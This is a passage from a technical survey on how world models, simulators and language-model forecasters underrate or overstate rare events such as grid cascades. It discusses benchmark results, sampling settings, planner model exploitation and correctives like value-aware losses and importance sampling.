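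Li and colleagues did not count how often each tool and task appear together in the training data, so the role of rarity is an inference. Part of the drop also has little to do with physics, as an odd request seems to make the whole video worse. With unusual tools, Sora 2's score for including the right objects and properties fell from 66% to 44%, and its score for picture quality fell from 3.4 to 2.7 out of 5.

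### Filling gaps in the data

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter simulator on 200 control tasks, ranging from robot arms to arcade games, with full control of the training data. They say a simulator hallucinates when its rollout looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. In the tasks they mapped, these errors clustered in states that seldom appeared in the training data, especially at the edges.

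The 20 tasks with the most data had 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least had 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally, which gave the smallest tasks about 14 times their previous weight. Their simulator has one part that compresses frames into codes and another that predicts the next codes. With the compressor trained the same way in both cases, equal sampling for the predictor improved rollout accuracy by 0.46 decibels over ordinary sampling, a reduction of about 10% in squared error. It also made the predictions more responsive to the agent's actions. Changing the sampling worked better than reweighting the loss, a method whose effect had faded in the experiment with cats and dogs.

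Sampling tasks equally leaves the right prediction within each task unchanged, because the frames usually show which task is running. Counting each cascade 100 times, by contrast, distorts the probabilities. A developer could train a grid model on extra hours of heavy load without this distortion if load is one of the model's inputs.

Hansen and Wang found that the amount of data was a poor guide to where the simulator would fail. A dungeon game varies much more between episodes than a swinging pendulum does, so the two need very different amounts of data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the number of frames per task scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on two kinds of failure, while three signals from inside the simulator scored between 0.87 and 0.94. One of these signals measures how far a predicted code moves when it is turned into an image and back.

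These scores don't settle whether hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage, as Hansen and Wang conclude. The amount of movement in a scene, which scored 0.93, predicted one kind of failure as well as the internal signals did. This is probably because Hansen and Wang defined that failure as doing no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves.

They also recorded 50 new episodes for each of ten tasks that the simulator had not trained on, then used the simulator to plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, random actions scored 0.12 and planning with no new data scored 0.28. Training on episodes of random actions lowered the planning score to 0.23, although it made the predicted frames far more accurate. Training on episodes chosen because the simulator seemed likely to get them wrong raised the score to 0.33, and training on episodes from people or expert programs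 raised it to 0.36. Each score comes from only three trials per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

An agent that plans can exploit a simulator's errors. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) used this tendency to collect training data. Its Minecraft simulator first trained on recordings of people looking for caves. A second network then played the real game and earned a reward when the simulator mispredicted what followed. A penalty kept this network's behaviour close to that of a network trained to play like people. The trajectories with the worst errors were stored, and the simulator trained on an equal mixture of these and the original recordings.

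For comparison, another copy of the simulator had the same amount of extra training on trajectories from the humanlike player, without an adversary. The table gives the error in predicted motion relative to the simulator before extra training.

| Test | Extra training, no adversary | Extra training with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Three building tasks | −9% | −13% |
| Hardest tenth of those clips | −15% | −21% |
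| 27 new combinations of actions | about −3% | −11.5% |

On the building tasks, most of the gain came from the extra training and a smaller part from the adversary. The adversary mattered much more for the new combinations of actions, which occur in neither the recordings nor the comparison data. Güzel and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps.

The method failed with a weaker penalty because the adversary learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large errors but none of the new combinations. Storing trajectories with large errors could cause another problem in a more random world. Some trajectories are hard to predict because the model hasn't learned the rule, and others because something improbable happened. Güzel and colleagues' ranking keeps a trajectory's priority high if its error doesn't shrink, so the improbable ones would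 stay in the store. If cascades filled the store for the example grid, and half the training data came from it, the model would estimate the chance of a cascade at about 50% instead of 0.1%.

### Common dynamics and a rare prescription

Rare outcomes can also benefit from what a model learns about ordinary weeks. Wang (2026), in *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes*, studied 147,173 patients in the United States during an advertising campaign for a heart drug. About 49,000 of them visited a relevant specialist, and 5,225 started a prescription. Wang's network summarises each patient's exposure to the adverts so far and outputs h, the probability that the patient will start a prescription in the following week. The chance of a prescription by week k is then

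1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k).

The training loss is the log loss on the outcome plus 0.3 times the squared error in predicting a second quantity, the patient's exposure to adverts in the following week. Wang argues that this second task helps most when the outcome is rare. A yes-or-no outcome gives information about the network's parameters in proportion to h(1 − h), which is around 0.009 for specialist visits and about a tenth of that for prescriptions. The adverts provide a much stronger signal in nearly every week. To test this, Wang trained the same network with and without the second task. The table gives the error in the forecast number of outcomes between the week of the forecast and week 52.

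| Outcome and training | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 13 | Week 26 | Week 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions, with adverts task | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 23.4% |
| Prescriptions, without | 5.2% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Visits, with adverts task | 7.5% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Visits, without | 6.6% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 5.7% | 15.5% |

Up to week 26, the additional task reduced the error for prescriptions and made no consistent difference for visits. Wang predicted this pattern, and it fits the earlier argument that a model can learn part of what it needs for a rare regime from common data. But the improvement could be chance. The number of prescriptions itself varies randomly, by about 4% for the 711 that remained at week 4 and 7% for the 206 at week 26. Even without the task, the errors are less than twice that variation, and an error of 0.8% is smaller than a perfect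 forecaster would usually get. The four good results are also not independent, because the forecasts cover the same patients. At week 39, with 76 prescriptions left, the task increased the error, though that could also be chance.

The prescriptions were also more common in the training data than in reality. Wang kept every patient who started one but only a sample of the others, so those who started one made up 1 in 28 patients in the training data, compared with about 1 in 2,100 of all eligible patients.

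A more serious limitation is that every model was given the record of future adverts as an input. In these data, the adverts stop once a patient has had the outcome, so the record partly reveals the outcome. When Wang set all future adverts to zero, the predicted share of patients who would visit a specialist rose from 31% to 89%. If this were a causal effect, it would mean that the adverts kept patients away from specialists. A real forecast in week 4 would not have that record, and Wang had not yet reported how well the model predicts without it.

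The most common method in the industry gave a rare outcome too much weight, the opposite of the expected bias. It trains a separate model for each forecast date and horizon, and at week 4 it predicted about 19,000 prescriptions among the test patients, when the true number was 711. A patient who starts a prescription counts as a positive example immediately, but one who doesn't counts as a negative example only after being observed for the whole period. Most of the usable examples for long horizons were therefore patients with prescriptions, and the models learned a rate of about 90% for an outcome whose true rate was 3%.

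## Forecasts and simulations by language models

A language model can be used to get a probability for a rare event in three ways, which can give different answers. An operator of the example grid could ask the model to state the chance of a cascade in the next hour. The operator could also have it write 1,000 accounts of the hour and count those with a cascade. With access to the model's internals, the operator could read the probability of each token in such an account.

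Next-token training acts directly only on the token probabilities. It rewards a model that writes a numerical forecast for predicting the number a writer would put there, and few writers put 0.1%. Simulated accounts are sampled from the token probabilities, but sampling settings alter those probabilities. A model could therefore give a cascading blackout a token probability of 0.001, write "5%" when asked how likely one is, and never produce one in 1,000 simulated accounts. Even the token probabilities reflect how often people write about blackouts rather than how often blackouts happen.

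### Replaying a game a thousand times

A stated probability is hard to check because real events happen only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking language models about computer games. One is FreeCiv, in which civilizations found cities, trade and go to war. The game's own AI played eight games with five civilizations each, and the researchers saved each game at turn 60. They then ran each saved game to turn 210 a thousand times, changing only the random seed. If a civilization splits in a civil war in 20 of the 1,000 runs, the true probability of that split is about 2%. The language models received a report on the game up to turn 60 and stated their own probabilities.

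The study tested 24 models, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lowest reasoning setting available. On 300 questions about events with a true probability of at most 5%, the true probability averaged 2%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

The second game was Micropolis, a version of SimCity. The researchers ran 15 cities without a player, with random disasters switched on. On 940 questions about rare events, the truth averaged 1.5% and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Here the more capable models overstated less. (Both papers on forecasting in this section measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.)

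The table gives the extra log loss, in bits, compared with stating the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 2%, a forecast of 20% adds 0.22 bits and a forecast of 0.2% adds 0.04.

| Forecaster | FreeCiv, rare events | Micropolis, rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Average language model | 0.332 | 0.142 |
| Best language model | 0.151 | 0.048 |
| Base rate from the other games or cities | 0.268 | 0.124 |
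| Always 5% | 0.030 | 0.035 |

No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, but that comparison is unfair because the forecast relies on knowing that every answer is 5% or less. A fairer comparison is the base rate, which is the average probability of the same kind of event, over the same period, in the other games or cities. Nine models beat the base rate in FreeCiv and 16 did in Micropolis.

### Questions chosen by their answers

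Lee and colleagues chose the rare-event questions by their true probability, which makes even an ideal forecaster's estimates look too high. Suppose an event has a 1% chance in half of all games and a 39% chance in the other half, and the report on a game doesn't show which half it belongs to. The best forecast is 20% every time. If a test kept only the games with a 1% chance, this forecast would look 20 times too high. Scoring weather forecasts only on record days creates the reverse problem.

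In FreeCiv, the base rate averaged 17% on the rare events, close to the language models' 21%. A forecaster who knew the usual frequencies but couldn't tell which cases were the rare ones would therefore have overstated their probability nearly as much as the models did.

The models also underestimated the probability of common events. On 750 FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the true probabilities averaged 50% and the forecasts averaged 31%. On 50 questions about nearly certain events, no model did better than always forecasting 50%. The main problem was that the forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities, at 0.19 on the 750 questions, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The models that beat the base rate on rare events were those that gave low forecasts for everything.

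The overstatement was not concentrated in disasters either. Forecasts of rare civil wars lost only 0.06 bits on average, while forecasts of whether a civilization would have an unlikely form of government lost 0.62.

The models' stated probabilities also depended on the prompt's layout. In a smaller Micropolis test with eight models, forecasts of rare events were 15 percentage points too high on average when each prompt contained one question, and 7 points too high when it contained 50. Part of the reason was that the instructions used the number 0.65 in an example of the answer format. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 a quarter of the time when the prompt contained one question, but only 2% of the time when it contained two. Excluding those answers removed only part of the difference. Because the stated probabilities are this sensitive to the prompt's layout, they are weak evidence of how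 much weight the model's training gave to an event.

Better knowledge of the game didn't clearly help with rare events either. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works. Among models of similar capability, those that knew more forecast moderately likely events better (a rank correlation of 0.59), but rare ones hardly better (0.12). This fits the earlier point that recalling facts about a regime differs from knowing how often it occurs.

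In another test, the models made a forecast and were then given one true fact about the next 30 turns of FreeCiv, for example that a civilization had lost three cities. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction about nine times out of ten, so they responded to the details, unlike the overshadowed models. But the revisions were often too large or too small, with no consistent tendency either way, and they didn't improve accuracy overall. The forecasts got worse mainly when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, such as a loss of cities before a question about the number of cities.

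### Growth that ends

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes an error that gets worse as models improve. The researchers asked models for five quantiles of a future number, such as the 90th percentile, which the outcome should have a 90% chance of staying below. They then scored the resulting distribution using CRPS.

The cleanest test used 50 synthetic epidemics. In each one, daily infections grew almost exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. Each model received 60 days of the rising phase as numbers, with no mention of a disease, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, so more capable models generally forecast worse. The correlation was +0.61 in a control where the series rose in a straight line and then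 dropped in the same way, and it was also positive when the drop was permanent. A drop alone therefore doesn't make more capable models forecast worse.

Extrapolating exponential growth is far more dangerous than extrapolating linear growth. A count that rises by 10% a day is about 300 times higher after 60 days and 490 million times higher after 210. A model that measures this growth rate exactly and applies it to 100 cases a day will forecast 49 billion cases a day after 210 days. A weaker model that detects only a vague upward trend will be much closer to the true number. If growth were linear, the same mistake of assuming that it continues would add only 210 days of constant increases.

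The top of the distribution matters so much because CRPS is proportional to the average penalty over all the quantiles, and each penalty grows with the size of the error. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. If cases in fact fall back to 100 a day, a forecast 90th percentile of 1,000 gets a penalty of 90, and one of 49 billion gets a penalty of 4.9 billion.

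In an early version of the FreeCiv benchmark, Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern for quantities that often decline, such as a civilization's treasury or territory. More capable models predicted the 90th percentile more accurately at the shortest range (a correlation of +0.78 between capability and accuracy) but less accurately at the longest (−0.57). Accuracy at the 10th percentile correlated only weakly with capability at every range.

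### Why this is not a failure to imagine crashes

The quantiles don't support the conclusion that more capable models give too little probability to a crash. A forecaster allows for a collapse by lowering the bottom of the distribution, and that part hardly changed with capability, while the distributions became wider. At the longest range in FreeCiv, only 61% of outcomes were below the predicted 90th percentile, so the upper quantiles were too low on average. The more capable models raised them, which made them right more often.

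Merrill and colleagues also turned the same answers into probabilities that the outcome would exceed a fixed level, and computed their Brier scores. By this measure, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.50. The Brier score for one forecast can't exceed 1, but CRPS has no upper limit, so a few quantiles that are far too high can outweigh many small improvements in CRPS.

The models do neglect one change of regime, the slowdown that every epidemic undergoes when it runs short of people to infect, even if nobody intervenes. A model that puts its 90th percentile above the size of the population is extrapolating growth as if it had no limit. This is a dynamics error in the branch where the growth continues. The synthetic epidemics can't show whether the models also put the chance of a break too low, because growth broke within the forecast period in all of them.

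Since the models saw only numbers, they also had no way to know there was a limit. Telling them what the numbers measured had mixed effects. For Covid-19, naming the country and starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though this may just have let the better models recall what happened. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, even though four models correctly described the economic crisis in answer to 46 of 48 direct questions. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual figure.

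### House prices, inflation and measles

The table gives the correlation between capability and accuracy on real data without labels.

| Series | Forecast range | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
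| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Recent influenza seasons in 10 US regions | All ranges together | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three kinds of data because the growth in these data was known to have ended, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look too optimistic on them. These results show that the error occurs outside synthetic data, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

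The influenza result could easily be chance, and so could a similar result for older influenza epidemics, based on only seven models. Still, the absence of a reversal makes sense, because extrapolation typically overshot by a factor of only three, even for the most explosive of those older epidemics.

Measles is the most informative case because the researchers didn't select seasons by how they ended. The 1,339 series cover every season and state with enough data and a peak of at least about 50 weekly cases. But the explanation that more capable models raise the upper tail too far doesn't fit most of these forecasts. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes were below the 90th percentile, so the typical forecast was much too low and raising it would usually have helped. (Lee and colleagues note that the forecasts start before the peak of a fairly large outbreak, which favours high outcomes.)

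The poor scores must therefore come from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. Five models had average errors above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks. Across 1,339 series, a single error of 134 million cases is enough to produce such an average. The correlation is also sensitive to which models are included. Without three similar models from the developer Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks weakened from −0.40 to −0.20, a value that could easily arise by chance.

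The reversal didn't reappear in the later FreeCiv test. The earlier version had a correlation of −0.42 at its longest range, whereas Lee and colleagues found +0.59 over all ranges and a positive correlation at each one. They used newer models, compared each forecast with 1,000 replays instead of one outcome, and left out questions about treasuries, which had shown the strongest reversal before. The models' upper quantiles were still too low. At the longest range, 56% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentiles, when at most 25% should have been. So the models that gave rare events a probability of 21% on yes-or-no questions also gave too little probability to high outcomes when they forecast quantities.

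Models trained on numerical series instead of text may be better calibrated. Adler, Chang and colleagues tested five such models on six datasets, including heart rates, crime and online reviews, and found no consistent over- or underconfidence (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). But their main measure covers the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it would not detect an error in the probability of a one-in-1,000 event.

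### Ten futures from each model

To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training. Each model continued the list of numbers ten times per series instead of giving quantiles, so the forecast consisted of ten simulated futures. The table gives the median CRPS 210 steps ahead for 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series.

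| Model | Epidemics | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was worst. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Merrill and colleagues used an unbiased version of CRPS, in which one runaway future among nine accurate ones adds nothing to the error, so a huge error means that at least two of the ten sampled futures were runaways.

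The experiment can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta released only the finished versions of its post-trained Llama models, which combine training to follow instructions, safety training and training on human preferences.

### How unlikely branches disappear

All four Llama versions generated their futures with a temperature of 0.8 and top-p sampling at 0.9. Both settings make improbable tokens rarer than the model's own probabilities imply. Temperature T replaces the probability p of each token with

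p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that a single token decides whether an account of the example grid continues with a normal hour or a cascade, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. A temperature of 0.8 reduces the cascade to about 1 in 5,600, and a temperature of 0.5 to one in a million.

Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a set level, here 90%, and discards the rest. The normal hour alone exceeds that level, so the cascade never appears. But an equally rare event can still appear if it develops gradually, with its improbability spread over several tokens. For example, a cascade that takes four steps, each with a probability of 18%, has an overall probability of about 1 in 1,000. At each step the alternative has a probability of 82%, which is below 90%, so top-p sampling keeps both.

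Sampling that favors likely tokens is especially apt to suppress changes of regime, because they can be unlikely at every step but very likely in the long run. If growth has a 1% chance of ending each day, there is an 88% chance that it ends within 210 days. If a model uses one token each day to decide whether growth ends, top-p sampling at 90% always excludes the 1% outcome, so growth continues in every simulation. A temperature of 0.8 without top-p sampling would reduce the 88% to 49%.

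A similar distortion may have contributed to the runaway epidemics, although the effect is less clear-cut in real forecasts, which spread their probability over many possible digits. It can't explain the differences between the Llama versions, which all had the same settings. An operator can avoid the distortion by sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation, but the samples then follow all the token probabilities, including those the model wrongly gives to gibberish.

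Preference tuning can suppress a branch before sampling begins. In this part of post-training, developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. A common version maximises the average rating minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's rating, and then rescales the results. If people rate an uneventful account of the hour higher than a blackout by 3β, the blackout becomes about 20 times rarer. If they prefer drama, it becomes more common. In both cases the new probability depends on what people like to read as well as on how often blackouts happen. More text about the grid in the original training wouldn't remove that distortion, because this stage doesn't minimise log loss.

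### Populations of average people

Researchers also use language models to stand in for people. A simulation may contain hundreds of agents that trade, vote or pass on rumours, each prompted to play a different character. Rare regimes in such a society, like a bank run, arise from how its members react to one another.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language-model agents tend to behave like an "average persona". Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variety than among people. In a game where players choose a number, GPT-4 favoured the same popular choices as people (33, 50 and 66) but picked other numbers much less often than people did.

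A moderate loss of variety among simulated agents can nearly eliminate extreme behaviour. Suppose a trait is normally distributed, and the agents have the right average but half the standard deviation of real people. A level of the trait reached by one person in 740 would then be reached by only about one agent in a billion.

A simulation that leaves out extreme individuals can also miss whole regimes. Wu and colleagues cite the threshold models that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, in which people act once enough others have acted. For example, a bank might have 100 depositors, of whom the first withdraws their money whatever the others do, the second does so once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first withdrawal sets off the second, and eventually all 100 withdraw. If every depositor is instead average and waits for about 50 others, nobody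 goes first, so the run never starts, however often the simulation is repeated.

Giving simulated depositors the right amount of variety isn't always enough either. If the second depositor waits for two withdrawals instead of one, the run stops after the first person, even though the average and spread of the thresholds have hardly changed. Identical agents can also make panics too common. If a rumour is just alarming enough to make the average depositor withdraw, identical agents will all withdraw at once, while many real depositors would leave their money in the bank.

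Some collective patterns can emerge without much variety among individuals. Wu and colleagues point to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods separate even when everyone has the same mild preferences. A simulation with language models reproduced this result. For questions that depend on variety, Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of the agents' behaviour with that of real people, and drawing only qualitative conclusions about the group if the agents' spread is too small. Giving each agent a different character in its prompt isn't enough, because the agents may still behave alike.

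## What follows for an agent that plans

An agent that plans uses its world model to compare actions, so an error about a rare regime matters to it only if the error changes which action looks best. Suppose that running the example grid near its limit gains 1 unit an hour and a cascading failure costs 5,000, while backing off to a lighter load gains nothing and carries no risk. An hour near the limit is then worth, on average,

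1 − 5,000q,

where q is the probability of a cascade. At the true probability of 0.001 this comes to −4, so the operator should back off. At a learned probability of 0.0001 it comes to +0.5, and the planner runs the grid near the limit. Over 1,000 such hours the true chance of at least one failure is 63%, but the model puts it below 10%.

The choice changes at q = 0.0002, so a model still leads to the right decision if it puts the probability at 0.0005, half its true value, or at 0.01, ten times too high. Overestimates do harm when failures cost less. If a cascade costs 500, an hour near the limit is worth +0.5, but a model that puts q at 0.01 gives a value of −4, and the operator gives up profitable hours. A planner that relied on the language models that overstated rare events in FreeCiv could easily make this mistake.

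A tenfold underestimate of q loses the operator 4 units an hour but barely affects training, because it adds only 0.0014 nats to the average log loss. An error in the dynamics can cause the same loss. Suppose the model has q exactly right, but the cascades it predicts always stop early and cost 500 instead of 5,000. The planner again arrives at +0.5, because its decision depends on the probability multiplied by the cost.

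### A perfect model and too few rollouts

Many planners estimate an action's value by averaging over rollouts. If such a planner has a perfect model and draws 500 rollouts of an hour near the limit, the chance that none of them contains a cascade is 0.999^500, or 61%. With no cascade, the average is +1 and the planner goes ahead. With one or more, the average is −9 or lower and the planner backs off. Over many attempts the estimates average −4, the correct value, but the planner makes the wrong decision 61% of the time. If it drew a fresh set of rollouts every hour, it would have a 45% chance of causing a failure within 1,000 hours. It would need about 3,000 rollouts an hour to cut the chance of drawing no cascade to 5%.

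Comparing several plans makes this worse. If ten plans are equally dangerous and the planner draws 500 separate rollouts for each, at least one plan will almost certainly show no cascades, and the planner will choose it. The algorithm in *DESPOT* (2016) tests every policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the same sampled scenarios. Each scenario is a list of random numbers that determines every chance outcome. If the same faults would bring down all ten plans, they now look safe or dangerous together, so the planner can't favor one just because its rollouts happened to contain no cascades. But the search tree contains only the histories that occur in those scenarios, and with 500 scenarios there is still a 61% chance that no branch has a cascade. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes such events as very challenging for planners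 that rely on sampling.

People who learn from their own samples make similar choices. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students chose between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half could press buttons to sample outcomes from each gamble as often as they liked before choosing. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, and the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

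The typical student drew 15 outcomes per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Students chose the gamble with a bad rare outcome 92% of the time when that outcome had turned up less often than expected, and 50% of the time otherwise. Small samples therefore explain much of the effect, as they do for the planner with 500 rollouts, but they may not explain all of it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* points out that even a physician with long experience can behave as if rare harms mattered too little, for example by relying on a few recent cases.

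### How planning selects for errors

A planner chooses the plan that looks best under its model, which may be one the model is wrong about. Suppose 100 settings run the grid near its limit, each with a true cascade probability of 0.001. The model is right about 99 of them but puts the probability at 0.0001 for the last. If the settings are equally common in the data, this error adds about 0.000014 nats to the average log loss. But the misjudged setting is the only one that looks profitable, so the planner chooses it every hour. A model's average error can therefore be far smaller than its error on the plan the agent carries out.

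Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to pass through the walls of a simulated maze. Such errors are most likely where the model had little data, as in rare regimes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies where one is strictly better in reality and the other is strictly better according to the model. On the grid, let θ be the share of hours that a policy spends near the limit. The policy's true value is −4θ an hour and its value according to the model is +0.5θ an hour, so any two policies with different values of θ meet the definition.

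The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions. Take any policy and find the small change that most improves it in reality, then the small change that most improves it in the model. If these point the same way for every policy, the model and reality rank all policies alike. If they differ anywhere, some small change makes a policy better in the model and worse in reality. (The theorem sets aside cases where every policy has the same value.)

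This sounds more alarming than it is. A model that ranks policies differently from reality obviously disagrees with it somewhere. The theorem adds that the disagreement can't consist only of ties, where one of them is indifferent and the other is not. It doesn't say that the disagreement is large, so the paper also derives a limit on its size. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and reality can't each prefer a different policy by more than roughly

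δh²,

where h is the number of steps over which the agent effectively plans. δ is the model's largest error about the next step, measured by total variation (the largest gap in the probability of any set of outcomes).

For the grid, a tenfold underestimate of q makes δ equal to 0.0009. With a planning horizon of ten hours and rewards that span about 5,000 units, the limit is about 450 units, or 400 by the paper's exact formula. The actual disagreement is much smaller, since the model prefers ten hours near the limit by only 5 units. But the disagreement can reach the exact limit in other environments. The limit also grows in proportion to the loss in the worst outcome, so this kind of guarantee is weakest for the rare disasters that an operator most wants it to cover.

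### Pessimism and repair

The usual defence is pessimism, which penalises plans that enter states where the model is uncertain. On the grid, a pessimistic planner might assume the highest cascade probability reasonably consistent with the data. After n hours without a cascade, that probability is about 3/n at the 95% level, so it falls below the break-even point of 0.0002 only after 15,000 hours, or about 20 months of continuous running. If new equipment had reduced the risk to one in a million, the operator would give up nearly 1 unit an hour while waiting for the evidence, and would never get it if the planner kept the grid away from its limit.

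Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model instead. A person sees two of its rollouts and picks the more physically realistic one. Training then raises the model's probability for the chosen rollout relative to the other. The person has to judge realism, because someone judging success at the task might prefer a rollout in which the agent takes a shortcut through the wall.

Each comparison carries little information. In small puzzle games, a model trained only on comparisons needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps. The method works better when it starts from a trained model and requests comparisons only for states where several copies of that model make different predictions. On a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen states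 raised it to 93.2%. A program with access to the true dynamics, not people, supplied the answers. The experiments measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not test how much better an agent would plan with the repaired model.

This method suits errors in dynamics that anyone can see, but it is less suited to errors in frequency, because a normal hour on the grid looks realistic whether the chance of a cascade is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. People comparing a normal hour with a cascade might even choose the normal hour because it is more typical, which would teach the model that cascades are rarer than they are.

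### No data from what an agent avoids

Experience corrects optimistic errors more readily than pessimistic ones. Suppose again that a failure costs 500, so that running near the limit is worthwhile, and that the operator decides after 1,000 hours. There is an 8% chance that three or more of those hours ended in a cascade, in which case the operator estimates q at 0.003 or higher and backs off. The log then gains no more hours near the limit, so the estimate stays too high indefinitely. An operator whose log contained no cascades would keep running near the limit and eventually have one, which would correct the estimate but also cause a blackout.

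An agent can lose the data that gives it good reason to be cautious. Many agents keep retraining their world models on stored experience, and a developer may delete old records because the world has changed. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) tested this on a simulated walking robot in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Partway through training, they halved the response of the robot's motors, either permanently or in alternating periods. The table gives the robot's score after the change, averaged over five runs.

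| Change to the motors | Training on full history | Training on newest 10,000 steps | Training on a diverse selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Alternately weaker and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Deleting old data helped when the earlier regime never returned and hurt when it did. The diverse selection did best or about equally well in both cases, but it lowered the score by 13% when nothing changed.

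An operator who backs off from the limit and keeps only the newest 10,000 hours of data will eventually have no data on cascades. A network retrained on those hours might lose what it had learned about cascades, and the planner might then return to the limit. Keeping the old cascades takes little storage, but the operator also needs to record how many ordinary hours near the limit accompanied them. If ten cascades occurred in 10,000 such hours and the operator kept only 1,000 of the ordinary ones, the stored data would suggest a rate of about 1% instead of 0.1%.

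An agent can deliberately collect rare cases in a game, as the adversary in Minecraft did, but nobody would cause a regional blackout to collect a few more examples.

### Losses that count the effect on decisions

Another approach is to change what the model learns from the data it has. Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses Lambert and colleagues' objective mismatch by putting the decision into the loss. In a simple version, the loss is

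(Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′))²,

where P(s′) is the true probability of the next state s′, P̂(s′) is the model's, and V(s′) is how much that state is worth. If a cascade is worth −5,000 and a normal hour 0, a tenfold underestimate of q has a loss of (0.0009 × 5,000)², or about 20. Under the Brier score the same mistake cost less than one millionth. The loss is still lowest at the true probability, so it avoids the distortion that comes from simply counting each cascade 100 times.

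The main drawback of this loss is noise, because training uses one observed outcome at a time rather than the true probabilities. With q at 0.001, the squared error in value is 25 for each normal hour and about 25 million for a cascade, so a few cascade hours can dominate the result. The loss also adds no new examples, so if the log contains no cascades, it drives q towards zero just as log loss does.

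*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relates this to the value equivalence principle, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Planning algorithms repeatedly set the value of a state to its immediate reward plus the average value of what follows, a step known as a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same updates for the policies and values under consideration. A grid model that put cascades at one hour in 100 and the loss from each at 500 would give −4 for an hour near the limit, which is the correct value. It would predict poorly but still lead to the right choice. This helps when a model has limited capacity, because it can leave out details that no decision depends on.

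The drawback appears when values change. Suppose new batteries limit the cost of any cascade to 200. An hour near the limit is now worth 1 − 0.2, or +0.8, but the equivalent model gives 1 − 2, or −1. If the model had learned the true probability, the agent would only have to update the cost. Decision-aware losses therefore suit a fixed task with known costs better than an agent whose goals or equipment may change.

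### Sampling more failures and correcting for them

When the problem is omission, the planner can draw rare events more often and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Each rollout gets a weight,

w = (probability under the model) / (probability under the altered simulator),

and the planner averages the weighted results.

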